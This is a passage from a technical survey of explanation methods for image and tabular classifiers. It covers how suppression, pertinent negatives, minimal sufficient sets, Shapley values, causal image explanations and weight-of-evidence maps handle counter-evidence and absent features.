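The least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones did. In ResNet-50, the effect was statistically significant in 2,036 of 2,048 channels. But the researchers had chosen these patches because they produced low activations. For the first two networks, the measure is also an average over all positions in the image, so a patch with a strongly negative response in its own corner lowers it even if the patch changes nothing elsewhere. The table therefore shows that most channels have patterns that produce negative responses, but not that these patterns affect the network's decisions.

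A further test examined the classifier's decisions. For every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted the channel's eight least activating patches along the photograph's border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Suppression probably did not cause most of these changes, because a patch that shows another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the researchers kept every neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the chosen patches changed 8.2% of predictions and random patches changed 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore had a measurable but much smaller effect, which might be larger with patches chosen for several channels instead of one.

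The researchers also looked at which patterns suppressed which channels. In three examples, a channel that supported one class responded negatively to a similar class. For instance, a channel important for "Border Collie" responded negatively to Leonbergers, another dog breed. This suggests that absences help to separate similar classes. However, the researchers picked the three patches shown for each channel by hand from eight candidates, and the other patches sometimes showed different concepts.

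### Removing a bias that rests on an absence

In a public collection of skin photographs, benign lesions often appear with colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. They then trained networks with and without a penalty on relevance inside the patch. The next table gives the average accuracy on three versions of the test images.

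| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on relevance for "benign" | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on relevance for both classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The second row shows a case the usual penalty misses. Let p be 1 if a patch is present and 0 otherwise. A network that adds 2p to the benign score has the same bias as one that subtracts 2p from the malignant score, because the decision depends only on the difference between the scores. Penalising the relevance for "benign" discourages the first network but not the second, which treats the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising the relevance for both scores discourages both networks.

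On images without patches, the network with both penalties reached 0.81, the same as one trained on unbiased data. The last column shows that patches still affected its decisions, since it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. This doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that they had removed the bias. The three methods ranked in the same order when only half of the benign training images had patches, and also with a vision transformer.

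### Whether the negative scores are noise

Relevance scores in deep networks are noisy, so a negative score on an image of another class doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence. As a control, Hesse and colleagues took images of the class that was supposed to depend on the absence and explained that class before and after inserting the missing feature.

In the green-pixel network, inserting a green pixel lowered the average score for "no green pixel" from 0.22 to −0.11 and raised the average negative relevance from 0 to 10.4. In the skin classifier, adding a patch to malignant images lowered the malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73 and raised the negative relevance from 927 to 1,469.

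The fall in the scores confirms that both networks responded to the inserted feature. But nearly two thirds of the negative relevance in the skin images was there before the patch was added. Similarly, for ResNet-50, photographs containing the least activating patches averaged 178 in negative relevance, while random photographs averaged 112. A single heatmap of a realistic image therefore contains too much negative relevance from other sources, so a user has to compare the scores with and without the feature.

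### Pertinent negatives

Doctors diagnose flu partly from symptoms a patient doesn't have. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such features pertinent negatives and propose a method that finds them for a single input. The method also finds pertinent positives, a small set of present features that produces the same class when everything else is blank.

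A pertinent negative is a small addition δ to the input x that changes the predicted class. The method searches for the δ that minimises

c·L + β·‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ·‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

subject to the condition that δ may add to the input but not remove anything from it. L is the original class's lead over its strongest rival after the addition, and c, β and γ set the importance of the terms. L can't fall below a chosen limit, so the search gains nothing from making the rival win by an ever larger margin. The two middle terms keep the addition small and confined to few inputs. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical images. It rebuilds unusual images badly, so the last term favours realistic additions.

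A pertinent negative must be able to change the decision, but an encoded absence need not. Suppose a class with score 2a − b competes with a class whose score is always 1.5. At a = 1 and b = 0, raising b above 0.5 changes the decision, so b is a pertinent negative. If the rival's score is always 0.5, no value of b up to 1 changes the decision, so b is not one. In both cases, the absence of b keeps the score one point higher than it would be at b = 1.

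Pertinent negatives also differ from inputs with negative relevance, although the same weight of −1 can produce either. If the word "not" has that weight, its absence supports the class and its presence counts against it. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that people who ask why an input belongs to a class mainly want the evidence in favour, including what is missing. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) treats the search for pertinent negatives as equivalent to the search for a counterfactual explanation, so existing methods for either can be used for the other. The restriction to additions still matters, because without it a change could also remove something that was present.

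### Tests on digits, invoices and brain scans

On handwritten digits, the pertinent negative for a 3 was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5, and for a 4 it was a line that would have made it a 9. The LRP heatmaps of the same digits showed the black background as neutral.

A second test used a network that sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Experts judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each group, and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives. For one high-risk invoice, the pertinent negatives were that the vendor was not registered with the company and lacked a standard business identification number. The experts accepted 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of LRP's. The researchers compared these figures only with the one for pertinent positives because neither method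 had a counterpart to the negatives. The test shows that the experts found the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanations described the network correctly.

The third test used a classifier of brain scans from 147 autistic and 146 other people. The researchers examined the results for ten people, five of whom were classified as autistic. For all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved connections in the default mode network, a group of brain regions. This agrees with earlier findings of weaker connections there, but the classifier was right only about 61% of the time, so explanations of its decisions are weak evidence about autism.

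In all three tests, adding the pertinent negatives changed the class every time. The method keeps only additions that change the class, so this result confirms that the search worked but does not independently support the explanations.

### When a black pixel is not an absence

In these digit images, a pixel value of zero means no ink. In natural images zero means black, and Hesse and colleagues object that a network may be responding to the presence of black rather than to a missing concept. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested treating the most common pixel value as "no signal" and any move away from it as an addition.

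Several of the same researchers later listed problems with extending the idea to colour images (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*). One is that a background can have any colour. If a method counts brighter pixels as additions, it can "add" to a black cat on a white wall until the cat disappears.

Networks also react to black areas as if they were objects. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares in photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content. A vision transformer divides the image into squares and can process any subset of them. When the researchers left squares out instead of blacking them out, its predictions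 stayed close to the original ones. This solves the problem of removing something that is present, but testing whether an absence matters still requires deciding what to add.

Luss and colleagues add named concepts instead of pixel values. They use a generative network to produce realistic images, and a set of functions to measure concepts such as makeup or high cheekbones. The search favours images in which these measures rise and none falls. For one face that a classifier labelled as not smiling, the pertinent negative was high cheekbones. In a survey of 200 people, participants preferred pertinent negatives to the other kinds of explanation.

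This method can report only the absences on its list of concepts, and it doesn't strictly forbid removal. One of its explanations changed a woman's face into a man's partly by removing her fringe. There was no ready-made list of concepts for photographs of skin lesions, so the researchers used features that a network had learned and chose which direction of each feature counted as an addition. Among their examples, one lesion would have changed class if it were lighter and another if it were darker, and both changes count as additions.

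## Explanations by sets of inputs that suffice or that must change

A pertinent negative is a group of additions that together change the decision, and it gives no single addition a share of the class score. Other methods explain every decision with a group of inputs, listing either inputs that are enough to fix the predicted class or inputs that have to change before the class can change.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

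A set of inputs is sufficient if the classifier predicts the same class whenever these inputs keep their actual values, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if removing any input from it would make it insufficient. Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A set is contrastive if changing only the inputs in it can produce another class, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it is contrastive.

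Suppose a classifier predicts a class if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1. It also receives a fourth input, x4, and ignores it. If all four inputs are 1, the sets are:

- minimal sufficient sets: {1} and {2, 3}
- minimal contrastive sets: {1, 2} and {1, 3}

Changing x1 alone does not change the class, because x2 and x3 still produce it. The input x4 appears in none of the four sets, so it is irrelevant in the sense that no minimal explanation contains it.

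Each family of sets determines the other. Changing only inputs outside a sufficient set cannot change the class, so a contrastive set must contain at least one input from every sufficient set. Any set that does so is also contrastive, because the unchanged inputs do not include a sufficient set, so some values of the changed inputs lead to another class. In the example, taking one input from each of {1} and {2, 3} gives the minimal contrastive sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Applying the same procedure to these sets recovers the minimal sufficient sets {1} and {2, 3}. An input that belongs to no minimal sufficient set therefore belongs to no minimal contrastive set either.

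A program can find a single minimal sufficient set by starting with all the inputs fixed and trying to release them one at a time, keeping an input fixed only if releasing it would let the class change. In the example, releasing x1 first leads to {2, 3}, while releasing x4, x3 and x2 first leads to {1}. Both sets are minimal and sufficient, so the explanation a user sees can depend on the order in which the program tries the inputs.

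These sets can show how inputs combine. When two inputs are both 1, AND has one sufficient set containing both inputs, while OR has two sufficient sets containing one input each. Their Shapley values are the same. Exclusive-or has the same sets as AND, so the sets don't distinguish those two functions, but the inputs to exclusive-or no longer look irrelevant.

### Why counter-evidence counts as irrelevant

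An input can lower the score and still belong to no minimal explanation. In the earlier example 3·x1 − x2, if both inputs are 1, then {1} is the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal contrastive set, and it leaves out x2.

The same happens to any input at its least favourable value, provided that moving it away from that value never lowers the score. Take a sufficient set that contains such an input. The set guarantees the class even with this input at its worst, and every other value would leave the score as high or higher. The set therefore still guarantees the class without the input, so it was not minimal. (With more than two classes, the condition applies to the predicted class's lead over each rival.)

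A slightly larger example shows what a user loses. Suppose the score is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3·x3, the classifier again predicts the class when the score is above zero, and x1 and x2 are both 1.

| Value of x3 | Score | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| 1 | 1 | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |

The explanations include x3 when it is 0, because the absence of counter-evidence helps guarantee the class, but not when it is 1, even though it then lowers the score from 4 to 1. Weight times input does the opposite, giving x3 a relevance of 0 when it is 0 and −3 when it is 1.

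The counter-evidence still shows up indirectly. When x3 is 1, changing either x1 or x2 is enough to lose the class, but when x3 is 0, it takes two changes. A user who saw only the second row would learn that the decision is fragile but not that x3 is the reason.

### The case against Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use minimal sets as a standard for judging relevance scores. They demand that an input in no minimal set receive a score of zero, and that an input in at least one such set receive some other score. Shapley values fail both demands on this classifier:

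if x1 is 1, output x2; otherwise, output x3

The value of a set of known inputs is the average output when every unknown input is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| x1, x2, x3 | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley values of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | {1, 2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

In the first row, x3 is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8, because learning that x3 is 1 raises the average output while x1 is unknown. In the second row, x1 belongs to a minimal sufficient set but has a Shapley value of 0. If only x2 is known, adding x1 raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and if only x3 is known, adding x1 lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. These two effects cancel, and adding x1 first or last doesn't change the average.

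To see how often this happens, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that map four binary inputs to a binary output. Each function has 16 possible cases to explain. The table shows the share of functions for which each problem occurs in at least one case.

| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero Shapley value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant input has a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
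| A relevant input has a Shapley value of zero | 11.90% |
| The first and third problems occur in the same case | 3.96% |

These shares make the problems look more common than they are in individual decisions. The second problem arose in 105,184 of about a million cases, or roughly 10%.

It was more common in decision trees trained on six public data sets, where it affected 995 of 3,200 cases, with rates from 3% to 59% across the data sets. No relevant input in these trees had a Shapley value of zero. The SHAP program also introduced errors, and its ranking of the inputs matched the ranking by exact Shapley values in only 113 of the 3,200 cases.

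The first two problems arise partly because Shapley values and minimal sets treat counter-evidence differently. In the first row of the example, the predicted output is 0, and x3 is 1, its least favourable value for that output. The Shapley value of 1/8 correctly shows that x3 pushes the average output towards 1, against the prediction, while the minimal sets leave x3 out.

The most extreme failure has the same cause. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct a function that outputs 1 only if x4 is 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}. This makes x4 irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the other inputs. But the output can be 1 only if x4 is 1, and learning that x4 is 1 raises the probability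 of that output from 3/16 to 3/8. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the prediction can be changed without changing x4, which is true because x4 already has the value that an output of 1 requires.

The paper proves that such failures exist for functions with arbitrarily many inputs. To construct an irrelevant input with a non-zero Shapley value, the proof starts with two functions. The second outputs 1 whenever the first does, and also in some cases where the first outputs 0. A new input switches between them. In the case explained, both functions output 0 and the switch is set to the second function, which outputs 1 more often, so the new input is again at its least favourable value.

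Counter-evidence does not account for every case. Consider a function that outputs 1 if x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. If x1 and x2 are 0 and x3 is 1, x1 alone fixes the output at 0. x2 is therefore irrelevant, but it has a Shapley value of −0.04, which supports the prediction instead of opposing it. Counter-evidence also does not account for the value of zero for x1 in the second row of the table, where opposite effects cancelled as they do in exclusive-or.

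### Different questions and a changed value function

One reply to this criticism is that the two measures describe different things, so they need not agree. A minimal sufficient set identifies inputs that guarantee the class, while a Shapley value describes how the average output changes as inputs become known. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that an input that is never needed to keep or change a prediction should have no importance. In support, they show that an adversarial example, which is an altered instance that receives a different predicted class, changes only relevant inputs if it changes no more inputs than necessary.

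That answer is enough only for users who want to know which inputs to keep or change. The minimal sets also depend on situations other than the actual one. When all three inputs of the switching classifier are 1, it outputs x2 and does not use x3. But x3 still counts as relevant, because {2, 3} would fix the output even if x1 were 0. Shapley values give x3 a score in the first row because they also depend on what the classifier would output if x1 were different.

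Another objection is that some of the counterexamples treat class labels as numbers. In one, a classifier predicts class 1 whenever x1 is 1, and otherwise predicts class 0, 2 or 3, depending on x2 and x3. When x1 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, only x1 matters for keeping or losing class 1. Yet x1 has the smallest Shapley value in absolute terms, at −0.04, compared with −0.17 for x2 and −0.29 for x3. However, these values are computed from averages of the labels, which mean nothing if class 3 is "dog" and class 1 is "cat". If the output is instead 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class, x1 receives ½ and the others receive 0.

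Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, accept that such examples can look artificial and turn to models whose outputs are real quantities. With one choice of numbers, their smallest model has these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both inputs are 1, x1 alone fixes the output at 1. But x1 has a Shapley value of 0, while x2 has a value of 1. Larger numbers in the first two rows can make the Shapley value of x2 arbitrarily large. The paper shows that similar failures occur in models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and in models that are smooth everywhere.

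Létoffé and colleagues remove this failure by changing what the method averages. They replace the output with a test that returns 1 if the output is the same as in the actual case, or close enough to it, and 0 otherwise. When the value of a set is the average of this test, x1 receives ½ and x2 receives 0. But the change does not help with classifiers that output only 0 or 1. The test then returns the output itself if the prediction is 1, and one minus the output if the prediction is 0, which only reverses the signs of the scores. In the switching classifier, x3 would still have a Shapley value of 1/8 or −1/8.

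A stricter value function removes the remaining failures. It gives a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the class, and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant input then never adds value, while a relevant one adds value in at least one order of adding the inputs. In the switching example, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the first row, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second. The scores are never negative, because knowing one more input can't undo a guarantee. They therefore meet both of Huang and Marques-Silva's demands only by leaving out counter-evidence.

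Scores that are zero exactly for the irrelevant inputs are also hard to compute, because they reveal which inputs are irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva use this to argue against there being an efficient way to repair Shapley values. For one family of logical circuits, a computer can calculate ordinary Shapley values efficiently, but deciding relevance is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

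The dispute is unresolved. The 2023 NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, and its authors recommend that readers consult the public reviews. In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues mention several repairs that others have proposed, but object that the repaired scores are no longer SHAP scores. In practice, a user cannot conclude from a Shapley value of zero that an input can be ignored, or from a large one that the input is needed to guarantee the class.

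### Causal explanations of images

Checking every possible value of the other inputs is rarely feasible for a photograph. An alternative uses actual causality, a theory of what it means for one particular event to cause another. Chockler, Halpern and their co-workers apply it to image classifiers by allowing each pixel only two values, its original colour or a baseline value. A set of pixels is sufficient against the baseline if the classifier still predicts the original class when all the other pixels are set to their baseline values.

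Sufficiency against a single baseline is a much weaker requirement than sufficiency for all values of the other inputs. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that the two coincide if the set has to work for every possible value of the other pixels, but they can differ with a single baseline. Take the score 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3·x3 again, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. x1 is sufficient against the baseline because the score is 2 when the other inputs are 0. But setting x3 back to 1 lowers the score to −1, which changes the class.

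The same thing happens in real photographs. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 classified as a ladybug, the same label it gave the whole photograph. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph, the classification changed to "adolescent newt". (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.) The added pixels were counter-evidence in that setting, but an explanation that gives only the sufficient set leaves them out.

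Kelly and Chockler call a set necessary if switching it off in the original image changes the predicted class. They call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller part of it is both. For the rule "x1, or both x2 and x3", with a baseline of 0, {1} is sufficient but not necessary, because x2 and x3 still satisfy the rule when x1 is switched off. The complete sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

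Switching off a complete set also shows which class the classifier predicts from the rest of the image. In a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a colobus monkey, the complete set lay around the muzzle, and switching it off changed the prediction to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The remaining pixels were therefore enough to suggest a monkey, but the network relied on the muzzle to distinguish a colobus from a guenon. Switching off the set identifies a rival class without the user having to choose one in advance.

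### Confidence thresholds and adjustment pixels

A sufficient set only has to keep the original class in first place. With a thousand classes, this can happen at a very low probability. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 gave "washbasin" a probability of 0.6 for the full photograph but only 0.04 for the sufficient set. They therefore require the set to reach a threshold of δ times the original probability. With δ = 0.5, the set for this photograph would need a probability of at least 0.3.

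A complete set can also give a higher probability than the whole image does, as it did for the washbasin (0.757). Kelly and Chockler then add more pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, until the probability matches the original to four decimal places. For the washbasin, matching the original probability took 82% of the image.

The adjustment pixels lowered the probability from 0.757 to 0.6, so as a group they were counter-evidence, given the pixels already shown and compared with the baseline. Yet the network classified the same pixels as a washbasin when they were shown alone. A group can support a class on its own and still weaken it when added to stronger evidence, for example if it raises a rival class's score more. Adjustment pixels can also raise the probability. If a complete set falls short of the original probability, the program adds the pixels it ranks highest to increase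 it. In both cases, the user doesn't learn whether any single pixel raises or lowers the probability.

### How many pixels are enough

Finding exact sets of this kind is intractable in general, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them with a program called ReX. It divides an image into four parts, switches off different combinations of parts, and records which combinations leave the class unchanged. It then subdivides the parts that matter, and repeats the process from 20 different starting divisions to produce a ranking of the pixels. ReX adds pixels to a blank image in this order and removes the same pixels from the original, until the first image has the original class and the second does not.

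The formal guarantees apply to the definitions more than to the sets that the program returns. A set built from the top of a ranking can contain unnecessary pixels. ReX checks only the blank and original images at each step, so it can miss other backgrounds on which the set would fail.

Kelly and Chockler tested ReX on three collections of photographs with ResNet-50, the smaller network MobileNet, and Swin-T, a vision transformer. They also built sets from the rankings of LIME and Grad-CAM. The table shows the average number of pixels in a sufficient set and the share of the image needed for a complete set to match the original probability.

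| Source of the ranking | Pixels in a sufficient set | Share of the image needed to match the probability |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 (about 4% of the image) | 53% |
| LIME | 7,037 (about 14%) | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 on ResNet-50, 30,465 on Swin-T | 59% |

About 4% of an image was enough to keep the predicted class, but reproducing the network's confidence took more than half. The sufficient sets are small partly because the test switches off the rest of the image, which removes counter-evidence as well as redundant evidence. The calculations took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet-50 and MobileNet and 16 seconds on Swin-T.

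The size of a sufficient set also depends strongly on the network. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. The average set covered 5% of the image for one of the largest convolutional networks and 25% for an older, smaller one. For all 15 networks, the sets were larger when the classification was wrong. In one network, they covered 12.2% of the image for wrong answers and 7.5% for correct ones.

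A small set doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses little of the image. Kelly and colleagues note that almost all the partly blank images differ from the training data, so set size may reflect how well a network handles such images. They also suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, where a network has learned the details of its training images too closely. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

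One image can also have several sufficient sets in different places, as a photograph of a peacock did. In that study, ReX reported only the set with the highest-ranked pixels. In theory, the number of sets can be very large. For example, a classifier might predict a class whenever at least 10 of its 20 inputs are 1. If all 20 are 1, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 such sets. Reporting only one gives the impression that the other ten inputs did not matter.

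If the classifier already assigns the predicted class to the baseline, such as a blank image, the minimal sufficient set is empty. This is likely when the class stands for an absence, such as "no tumour". In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) also consider sets found by masking less informative for such images, and propose adding something to the image instead of masking parts of it.

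Their method takes a scan that the classifier labelled as healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labelled as diseased. It then shifts pixels in a small area of the healthy scan towards the values in the diseased scan's sufficient set until the label changes. The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and report that it changed the classifiers' predictions while altering the images less than methods that rely on generative networks. The altered area does not have to look like a real tumour. If a patch that no doctor would recognise as disease can change the label, the classifier has a weakness.

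## Explanations that report evidence for and against separately

A sufficient set can leave out an input that counts against the class, even if that input nearly reversed the decision. Other explanations show such inputs by reporting how strongly each input counts for or against the class. Several are based on weight of evidence, a measure that Charles Sanders Peirce described in 1878 and the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950.

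### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence of an observation e, for a hypothesis h against an alternative h′, is

W = log₂ [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observation if h is true divided by its probability if h′ is true. A positive weight favours h, a negative weight favours h′, and a weight of zero favours neither. By Bayes' rule, the weight also equals the log odds of h after the observation minus the log odds before it.

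Suppose a doctor makes three observations about a patient who is as likely as not to have a disease:

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits | Odds of disease afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 | 8 to 1 |
| Second | 1/2 | −1 | 4 to 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 4 to 1 |

The weights match the relevance scores of 3, −1 and 0 in the three-input example. They add up to 2 bits, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

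If only one patient in a hundred has the disease, the same 2 bits raise the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. The weights are the same in both cases because they measure only what the observations add. People often neglect how common a disease is, so it helps to show the starting odds separately.

Weight of evidence also applies to absences. If 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 40% of patients without flu do, a fever has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a weight of 1 bit. Having no fever has a likelihood ratio of 20% to 60%, or a weight of about −1.6 bits. Unlike weight times input, weight of evidence doesn't depend on how the programmer codes an absence. It also needs no baseline input, because it compares two hypotheses about the same observation. But it requires knowing how probable the observation is under each hypothesis.

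### Observations that depend on each other

Weights add up in this simple way if the observations are independent among the cases where h is true, and also independent among the cases where h′ is true. Otherwise, each new observation needs a weight that takes the earlier ones into account:

W(e1 and e2) = W(e1) + W(e2 given e1)

Suppose a test result has a weight of 3 bits and a clerk enters it twice. Once the doctor knows the first entry, the second is certain under both hypotheses, so its weight is 0 and the odds remain 8 to 1. Adding 3 bits for each entry would wrongly give odds of 64 to 1.

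The order of the observations can change how the total weight is divided between them, but it doesn't change the total. In the earlier suppressor example, x1 was the sum of the class signal and some noise, and x2 was the noise alone. When x1 = −2 and x2 = −3, x1 has a weight of −0.64 bits if it comes first. Adding x2 then determines the class, so its weight is infinite. In the other order, x2 has a weight of 0 and x1 has the infinite weight. A user who saw only one order could conclude that x2 was decisive or worthless, depending on which order it was.

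### Ruling out classes step by step

In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues turned weight of evidence into a general method for explaining classifiers. Most of them had already tried the idea on two simple applications in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019). They concluded from research on how people explain things that an explanation should show, in a few simple steps, why the model rejected each alternative.

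Their method therefore rules out groups of classes one after another:

1. It divides the remaining classes into a group that contains the predicted class and a group to rule out.
2. It shows the odds between the two groups before any input counts.
3. It computes a weight for each input, or for each group of related inputs, and adds the weights up.
4. It repeats the procedure within the first group until only the predicted class remains.

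If a classifier predicts flu, the first step might show why the symptoms favour viral over bacterial diseases, and the second why they favour flu over other viral diseases. A symptom can count for the prediction in one step and against it in the next. When the classes have no natural grouping, the method searches for a split that has strong evidence and divides them roughly in half, so a thousand classes take about ten steps.

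Most classifiers compute the probability of a class given the inputs, but weight of evidence is calculated from the probability of the inputs given a class. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to estimate the latter for each class that the classifier predicts. For images, they recommend neural networks that can learn how the inputs depend on each other. Where fitting such a model isn't feasible, they suggest naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class.

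This shortcut can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a classifier uses only x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. If x1 has a weight of 3 bits, a naive Bayes model also gives x2 a weight of 3 bits, for a total of 6 bits, even though the classifier ignores x2. A large weight therefore shows that an input's value is typical of the cases the classifier assigns to the class, but not that the classifier used that input.

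The researchers found that they could estimate the weights well from a limited number of cases, although accuracy fell as the number of inputs rose. The classifier here was itself a naive Bayes model, so the independence assumption was correct. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure the error that arises when this assumption is false.

### Replacing one patch at a time

Zintgraf and her co-workers had already applied weight of evidence to image classifiers. Their method, prediction difference analysis, is the subject of Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. It asks how the odds of a class would change if the classifier could not see one patch of the image:

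1. It replaces the patch with random values that are plausible given the surrounding pixels.
2. It runs the classifier on the altered image and repeats this with other random values, ten times in all.
3. It averages the ten probabilities of the class.
4. It subtracts the logarithm of the odds for this average from the logarithm of the odds for the original image.

The patches overlap, so a pixel's final score is the average score of all the patches that contain it. If the original probability is 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and the average probability without a patch is 0.5 (even odds), the patch gets 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the average rises to 0.89 (odds of about 8 to 1), the patch gets 2 − 3 = −1 bit and counts as evidence against the class.

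In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier account of the method, GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a tabby cat. An ear was strong evidence for that class, but large parts of the face were evidence against it. The paper suggests that the face may have looked more like another kind of cat. In a photograph of a penguin, the head was evidence for the class in a VGG network but against it in AlexNet.

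The scores can't simply be added up. The method scores each patch with all the other patches visible, as if it were the last observation to arrive. Two patches that carry the same evidence therefore both get a score of zero, like the inputs of OR when removed one at a time. Good's rule for dependent observations would give the full weight to whichever patch came first.

Prediction difference analysis draws replacement patches from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises this distribution as a poor model of natural images. The paper also notes that ten samples are few, and that explaining one image can take more than an hour on a large network.

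In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020), VGG19 gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.44 for "ptarmigan". Replacing part of the bird with such random values lowered the probability to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it further, to 0.16. In bits, the background would score 2.0 and the bird 1.7. The researchers attribute the drop for the background to the altered image looking unlike anything in the training data. A positive score can therefore come from the replacement rather than from the patch it replaced.

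### Pointwise mutual information maps

Yi and colleagues trained a neural network to generate more realistic replacements. It predicts a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the surrounding area of 24 by 24, and draws several versions of it. They also changed the measure. Pointwise mutual information compares probabilities instead of odds:

PMI = log₂ [ p(class with the patch) / p(class without the patch) ]

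The two measures always have the same sign, but their sizes can differ greatly, as these invented cases show:

| Probability with the patch | Average probability without it | Weight of evidence in bits | Pointwise mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | −1 | −0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 3.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | −3.33 | −0.01 |

When the classifier is confident in a class, pointwise mutual information scores evidence against that class close to zero. No probability can exceed 1, so at a probability of 0.99 the score can't fall below log₂ 0.99, or about −0.014 bits. Weight of evidence has no such limit. In the last row, the patch cuts the odds of the class to a tenth, but its pointwise mutual information is close to zero.

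The maps can still be informative when a classifier is uncertain or wrong. VGG19 misclassified an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. In the map for "ox", the face counted for the class and the horns against it, while in the map for "hartebeest" the horns counted for the class. The researchers attribute this to the training photographs, in which every hartebeest had horns but some oxen did not. The network also misclassified a parachute as a balloon. The orange fabric counted for "balloon" and the ropes against it, so the network had responded to the ropes, but not strongly enough.

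Yi and colleagues checked whether the negative scores mark real counter-evidence by gradually removing the areas with those scores from ImageNet photographs. The average probability of the predicted class rose. In Nyiri and Gibaru's test on digits, by contrast, removing pixels with negative relevance had made the correct class less likely.

The rise in probability is partly built into the method, because an area gets a negative score only if replacing it raises the probability. But the scores come from replacing one patch at a time, and the test removed many areas together, so it also shows that, at least on average, the separate effects did not cancel out or reverse when combined.

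Across 5,000 photographs, the maps were also better than prediction difference analysis at finding the areas whose removal lowered the probability fastest. They took up to half an hour per image to produce, but the researchers say that drawing fewer samples and skipping some patch positions would cut this to a couple of minutes with similar results.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

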